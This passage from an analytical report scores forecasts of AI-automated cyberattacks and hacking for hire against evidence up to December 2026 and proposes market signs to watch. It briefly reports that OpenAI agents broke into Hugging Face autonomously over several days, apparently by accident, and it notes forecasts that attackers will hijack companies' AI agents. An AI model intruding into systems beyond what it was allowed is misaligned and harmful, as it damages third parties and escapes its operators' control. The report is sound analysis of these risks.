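Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why fixes and attacks take about as long as before. Defenders may have handled many more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't record.

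The first explanation fits large software companies fairly well. They published far more flaws, Chrome fixed outside reports slightly faster, and the firms in Mosk's study did not slow down. It fits open-source projects much less well. Thousands of Anthropic's reports to them have no known patch, and anyone with a similar model could find many of the same flaws. If attackers were searching that code on a large scale, the number of exploited flaws would probably have risen more by the summer.

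The catalogues could also miss a large increase in attacks, because they count exploited flaws rather than victims. The attacker who broke into 395 organisations through PaperCut used two flaws that others had already exploited, so the campaign did not raise the count. If a hired hacker tricks a lawyer into giving away a password, the catalogues would not record the attack.

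## Forecasts of automated hacking and how they have fared

Several forecasters made predictions about AI and hacking with deadlines around the end of 2026. Most wrote about cyberattacks in general, not hacking for hire.

### Capability, adoption and harm

Capability forecasts predict what an AI system will be able to do, such as complete an intrusion in a test. Adoption forecasts predict how many criminals will use or sell that ability, and harm forecasts predict the effect on victims. A capability forecast can come true even if criminals ignore the new ability, and criminals can adopt a tool without hurting more people. In spring 2026, for example, ransomware groups were using AI more widely but claimed slightly fewer attacks than in the winter.

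In November 2025, Ryan Flores, a researcher at Trend Micro, which sells protection against attacks, predicted that 2026 would be the year cybercrime "stopped being a service industry and became a fully automated one" (Trend Micro, 2025). Flores expected AI agents to find weaknesses, exploit them and make money from them without human input. The forecast mixed capability with adoption. A single agent could prove that such attacks are possible, but the industry would become fully automated only if most criminals changed how they work.

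Harm is the hardest of the three to attribute to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, quotes one who thinks attacks that "include AI" already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year. That estimate counts the whole loss from an attack even if AI played only a small part, so it is weak evidence of how much damage AI has added.

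### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method is to measure how fast AI systems have improved and assume that rate will continue. The result depends heavily on the rate used. AISI measured an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, so the time horizon would have to double just over six times to reach that length. That would happen in late 2029 at AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, or in early 2028 at the 4.7 months AISI estimated three months later.

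An early version of Claude Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts in July 2026. This suggests that both dates were probably much too late, although the comparison is rough. Opus 5 could use 40 times as many tokens as the models in the time-horizon tests, and The Last Ones is a single range rather than a full set of tasks.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) used a more elaborate version of this method. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research a thousandfold by December 2027. Dean used an S-shaped curve to project AI systems' scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. He then converted the scores into a "hacking horizon", the time five top professionals would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The hardest Cybench problem had taken the fastest human team 25 hours, but Dean assumed that real hacking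 is about five times harder than a competition, because a team may have to try several approaches before one works. A model that solved every Cybench problem would therefore have a hacking horizon of five hours.

The factor of five is an educated guess, and every later number depends on it. Trend forecasts generally have this weakness, because test results are easy to measure but someone has to decide how they relate to real attacks.

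### Asking experts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases its forecasts on secret intelligence, published research and companies' knowledge. It uses words such as "likely" for fixed ranges of probability, which makes its forecasts easier to check than most. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that more advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025. NCSC also expected AI hacking tools to become a commodity in criminal markets from about 2025. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027".

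Outsiders can't check an expert's reasoning when it depends on secret sources. Experts may also know today's attackers so well that they underestimate how quickly the tools will change, and some have a commercial interest in what they forecast. In late 2025, Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, expected that attackers would benefit from AI sooner than defenders in 2026 and that there would be more public reports of AI attacks, according to Axios' *Malicious hackers will get a big AI boost in 2026*.

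More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A panel that large reduces the influence of any one person but can be slow. The report came out in February and mostly described the evidence at that time. It stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

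### Scenarios and prediction markets

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of a workshop at Oxford, describes several scenarios involving technology that its authors considered plausible within five years. In one, companies use neural networks to improve fuzzers. A year or two later, criminal groups in eastern Europe use the same technique to keep adding new exploits to a piece of ransomware, which infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people pay €300 each.

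Ten million such payments alone would total €3 billion, several times what ransomware victims are thought to have paid in all of 2024. The authors warned that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so it would be unfair to judge the story as one. It has been more accurate about the victims than about the scale. In the story, fully patched systems mostly survive and neglected ones are compromised, much as in the PaperCut attacks.

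Scenarios are useful for working out how one event could lead to another, but their detail makes them seem more probable than they are. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 20 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 20%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to be careful. The price is less reliable when few people trade. The outcome must also be something everyone can verify, which is a serious problem for hacking for hire because the clients hide. People could trade on whether a court will convict somebody by 2028 of selling automated break-ins, but the result would depend partly on how fast police and courts work.

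### The forecasts scored

The table uses public evidence up to 5 December 2026. A claim counts as right if what it described had happened by its date, and wrong if not. A forecaster who called an event unlikely is therefore wrong if it happened, but one such miss is weak evidence of poor judgement, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

| Forecast | Subject | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
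| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, February 2018 | Adoption | Without better defences, AI lets more people attack, faster and against more targets; five-year outlook | Partly right, but years late |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Adoption | More advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Right, on public evidence |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Adoption | AI hacking tools become a commodity from about 2025 | Partly right |
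| Dean, April 2025 | Capability | The best US model has a five-hour hacking horizon in December 2026 | Probably right |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Capability and adoption | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Wrong on capability, undecided on adoption |
| Trend Micro, November 2025 | Adoption | Cybercrime becomes fully automated in 2026 | Wrong |
| Tobac in Axios, late 2025 | Adoption | More companies and researchers report AI attacks in 2026 | Right |
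| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | Capability | Agents cannot yet work alone for long periods | Mostly right at the time, out of date by July |

NCSC's 2025 forecast is the hardest to score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over several days, using unreported flaws and with no person directing them. This was a fully automated, advanced attack in any ordinary sense, but it was an accident. The attacker behind exploit_agent deliberately built an automated system, though it used published patches to attack web applications, and Google has not said how many break-ins it completed. NCSC also wrote that skilled people would have to stay involved, which is still true of most known criminal attacks. The forecast may also cover 2027.

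NCSC warned that "technical surprise is likely". It thought only the most capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to get the most out of AI in advanced attacks. In 2024 it had also expected attackers to need high-quality data on exploits to train their own systems. The surprise seems to have come from general-purpose models, which made much of that unnecessary. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model that anyone could get. NCSC had allowed for this in 2024, when it described a realistic possibility that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread.

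Dean's five-hour forecast seems close, although nobody has published a hacking horizon that exactly fits Dean's definition. Five people working for five hours do up to 25 hours of work, similar to the 20 expert hours that The Last Ones requires. Opus 5 succeeded at The Last Ones more often than the 50% that Dean's measure requires. But that range has no defenders, so a model might do worse on a real task of the same length. Dean also expected China's best model to have a shorter horizon of two hours at the end of 2026, which fits the evidence that leading Chinese open-weight models are some months behind.

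Trend Micro was right that agents could find and exploit weaknesses without help, but wrong about the ransomware industry, where groups still have human affiliates and sellers still rent out separate parts of an attack. No agent is publicly known to have collected and laundered the money by itself. The full forecast, in *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, also mixes two standards by predicting "fully automated" ransomware that needs "minimal human input". If a handful of human decisions counts as minimal, Chinese government hackers reached that level in their 2025 espionage campaign, before Trend Micro published its prediction. Ransomware gangs have not reached full automation if that means no human decisions.

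*International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was out of date within months. It describes agents that fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress, and gives an average doubling time for task length of seven months since 2019. By then AISI was already measuring a doubling time of 4.7 months on security tasks. A long-term average hides recent acceleration, and a report that many people must agree on is likely to rely on older evidence.

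In this small group of forecasts, sceptics tended to underestimate what AI systems could do, while a company selling protection overestimated how quickly criminals would reorganise around them. No forecast in the table predicted a specific amount of harm. The 2018 paper came closest to explaining the uneven progress. It predicted that AI would do best at tasks with an accurate simulation, quick signs of progress, plenty of examples of human success, or little need for common sense. Heelan later used similar reasoning to distinguish exploits, which agents can practise on a copy of the software, from live break-ins, which they cannot practise.

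### Forecasts that nobody can score

Fortinet, another seller of security products, warned that autonomous AI systems "may" carry out attacks in 2026 without human oversight, according to BusinessWorld's *Autonomous AI systems to drive cyberattacks in 2026, says Fortinet report* (2025). Because Fortinet said "may", a year with no such attacks would not have contradicted the warning. CRN India's *Fortinet’s 2026 Cyberthreat Predictions* reports a second prediction, that by 2027 cybercrime will operate "at a scale comparable to legitimate global industries". This is hard to test because global industries vary widely in size, and Fortinet could mean revenue, staff or damage.

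A year later, Manky (2026) wrote for Fortinet, in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, that events in 2026 "support that assessment", meaning the prediction that automation and specialisation would help criminals work more efficiently. The prediction was so general that events in almost any year since the 1990s would have supported it.

Vasquez (2025), in *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary*, quotes Mark Stockley of the security company Malwarebytes, who said agents could make ransomware attacks on large, rich companies "an everyday norm". Stockley reasoned, sensibly, that a shortage of skilled hackers limits these attacks, but he gave no date or probability. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months.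 This forecast has a date, but the event is vague because any use of machine learning would count, including one that nobody could detect.

Sceptics can be just as vague. In May 2026 the Edinburgh researcher Ben Collier told industry "don't panic yet". His advice matched the forum evidence, but "yet" could mean a month or a decade.

### What forecasters have said about hired hackers

Only the two NCSC forecasts in the table use the term "hackers for hire", and neither gives a price, a number of victims or a probability for an automated service.

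In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to help less-skilled hired hackers most with deceiving people and stealing passwords over the next two years, though from a low starting point. It expected less help with researching targets and copying data, even less with malware and exploits, and none with moving through a network. Nobody has published data on hired hackers that would test this forecast. The ranking resembles what researchers found among criminals generally, who used AI mainly for messages, research and routine work.

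The prediction that AI would not help attackers inside networks was probably the first to stop being true. By summer 2026, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had completed a simulated attack on a whole company network in one of ten attempts. A beginner might still struggle to use the model against a real network.

Hired hackers have relied mainly on phishing, so NCSC's assessment, which emphasizes deception, is more relevant to hacking for hire than forecasts of exploit writing are. In 2025, NCSC added that skilled criminals would sell AI hacking tools "as a service", which would help hired hackers gather information and disrupt victims' systems. Under that forecast, hired hackers would buy better tools, but their clients would still deal with a person.

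*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018, includes a story in which an AI system and people divide the work of an attack. The AI system studies a security manager's online profile and works out that an advertisement for model trains would tempt her. A human freelancer then builds the exploit, and the attackers put her stolen password up for sale. By 2026, AI systems could sometimes do the freelancer's job too.

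### Expectations for 2027

Most of the newest forecasts come from companies that sell protection against cyberattacks. Trend Micro's TrendAI business predicts that criminals will "increasingly delegate entire intrusions" to AI systems that coordinate existing criminal tools (Gibson, 2026, *Security threats to look out for in 2027*). As evidence, it cites an FBI case from November 2026 in which an attacker using the ARTEX program went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The description doesn't cover whether the attacker then stole data or got paid.

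The prediction is also weaker than last year's. Trend Micro had expected full automation in 2026 and now expects criminals to delegate more in 2027. The new prediction is more likely to come true, but even a small increase in delegation would satisfy it.

Another TrendAI prediction, which is much easier to check, is that by the end of 2027 criminal markets will price compromised computers according to the access to AI services they provide. Sellers already price stolen Claude accounts by subscription type and remaining allowance, so this would extend an existing practice. TrendAI also expects criminals who steal cloud accounts to use them for AI more often than for producing cryptocurrency. Both changes would make computing cheaper for attackers, but neither would prove that anyone can buy a break-in.

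Manky is more cautious. He thinks criminals will adopt AI services if they produce useful results at an attractive price, and notes that advertised abilities often fail to become reliable services. He also expects attackers to hijack the AI agents that companies use. This could matter a great deal to hired hackers, because an agent that already reads a director's email has access to what the client wants, and the attacker may not need a software flaw to misuse it.

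*How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Kaspersky, also a security company, expects attacks involving AI agents to become more common and the future of bug bounties to remain uncertain. The first forecast is very likely to be right but isn't very informative, since few cases are known so far. Google, which also sells security services, is more specific. It expects automated AI attacks to get better at hiding, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026). Google had recently described attackers' agent programs as fast but easy to notice, so this would be a change, and it would especially help hired hackers.

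Dean, who does not sell protection against hacking, makes by far the boldest forecast. The table compares that forecast with what would happen if the hacking horizon kept doubling every 4.6 months, the rate Dean assumed for 2026.

| Date | Dean's forecast | Same rate as in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 9 hours |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 17 hours |
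| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 30 hours |

Dean's rate for 2026 is almost the same as the one AISI later measured. For 2027, Dean switches from extending benchmark scores to assuming that hacking ability will grow along with the speed of AI research, which AI itself accelerates. Under that assumption, the horizon doubles every 24 days on average. By December 2027, a model could do work that would take five top professionals about a century of ordinary working hours.

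The success of the 2026 forecast is therefore little evidence for the 2027 one, which depends on a different assumption. August will be a better test than April because the values in the two columns will be far enough apart to distinguish. Someone would first have to build much longer tests, since AISI's longest security task takes an expert only 12 hours.

One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing, within five years AI will be able to solve any security problem that is solvable today. If that length starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it would reach about 380 hours in five years, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. Neither figure includes the time a criminal needs to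 find clients and get paid.

### Signs to watch for

Better evidence about automated hacking for hire would come from what clients can buy and whether sellers deliver it.

| Sign | Evidence for an automated service | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for completed break-ins to targets that buyers name | Many sellers charge similar prices for months, and prices fall as computing gets cheaper | Prices stay high or differ widely between sellers |
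| Test purchases | Most sellers deliver | Most sellers ignore buyers or cheat them |
| Share of a ransom that goes to the person who breaks in | Falls well below 80% | Stays near 80% |
| Choice of victims | More people with little worth stealing lose accounts to rivals or former partners | Attackers mostly choose whoever is exposed |
| Court cases and leaked company records | Agents carry out orders for many clients | Staff still do most of the work |

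Stable prices for completed break-ins would be especially good evidence. Advertisements are easy to write, but sellers can't keep charging similar prices for long unless buyers know roughly what they will get. The prices have to be for targets the buyer chose, because cheap access to a random company could mean only that many companies are easy to enter.

Researchers could test the market directly by repeating the experiment of Mirian and colleagues, in which only three of 27 services got into a mailbox, for $307 to $460. If most sellers in a new experiment succeeded for under $100, even against victims who did not click on every link, that would be strong evidence that this kind of hacking had become a commodity, whether or not the researchers could tell which steps an agent had done. Prices alone could be misleading, because better defences at Google might raise them even as agents made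 the work cheaper.

The affiliate's share of a ransom is a less direct sign of automation. Artem Stryzhak, an affiliate, kept 80% of his ransoms because he arranged the break-ins. If agents let many more people arrange break-ins, those people should compete for access to the ransomware and accept a smaller share. The share might stay high anyway, because it also pays affiliates for the risk of prison.

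The NCSC suggested in 2024 that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. Such a rise would be a useful warning, but it could have other causes and would not show whether anyone had hired the attackers. Benchmark scores and counts of new flaws are even weaker evidence of whether hacking for hire is being automated.

A forecast that hacking for hire will be automated also needs a deadline. Strong open-weight models have been available since the summer of 2026, and two years would be a reasonable time for criminals to build a service around them. If most sellers contacted in test purchases at the end of 2028 still did not reply or turned out to be frauds, the prediction of a cheap public service would look wrong, or at least much too early. That result would be weaker evidence about firms that find clients through recommendations,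 since they could automate most of their work without lowering their prices.
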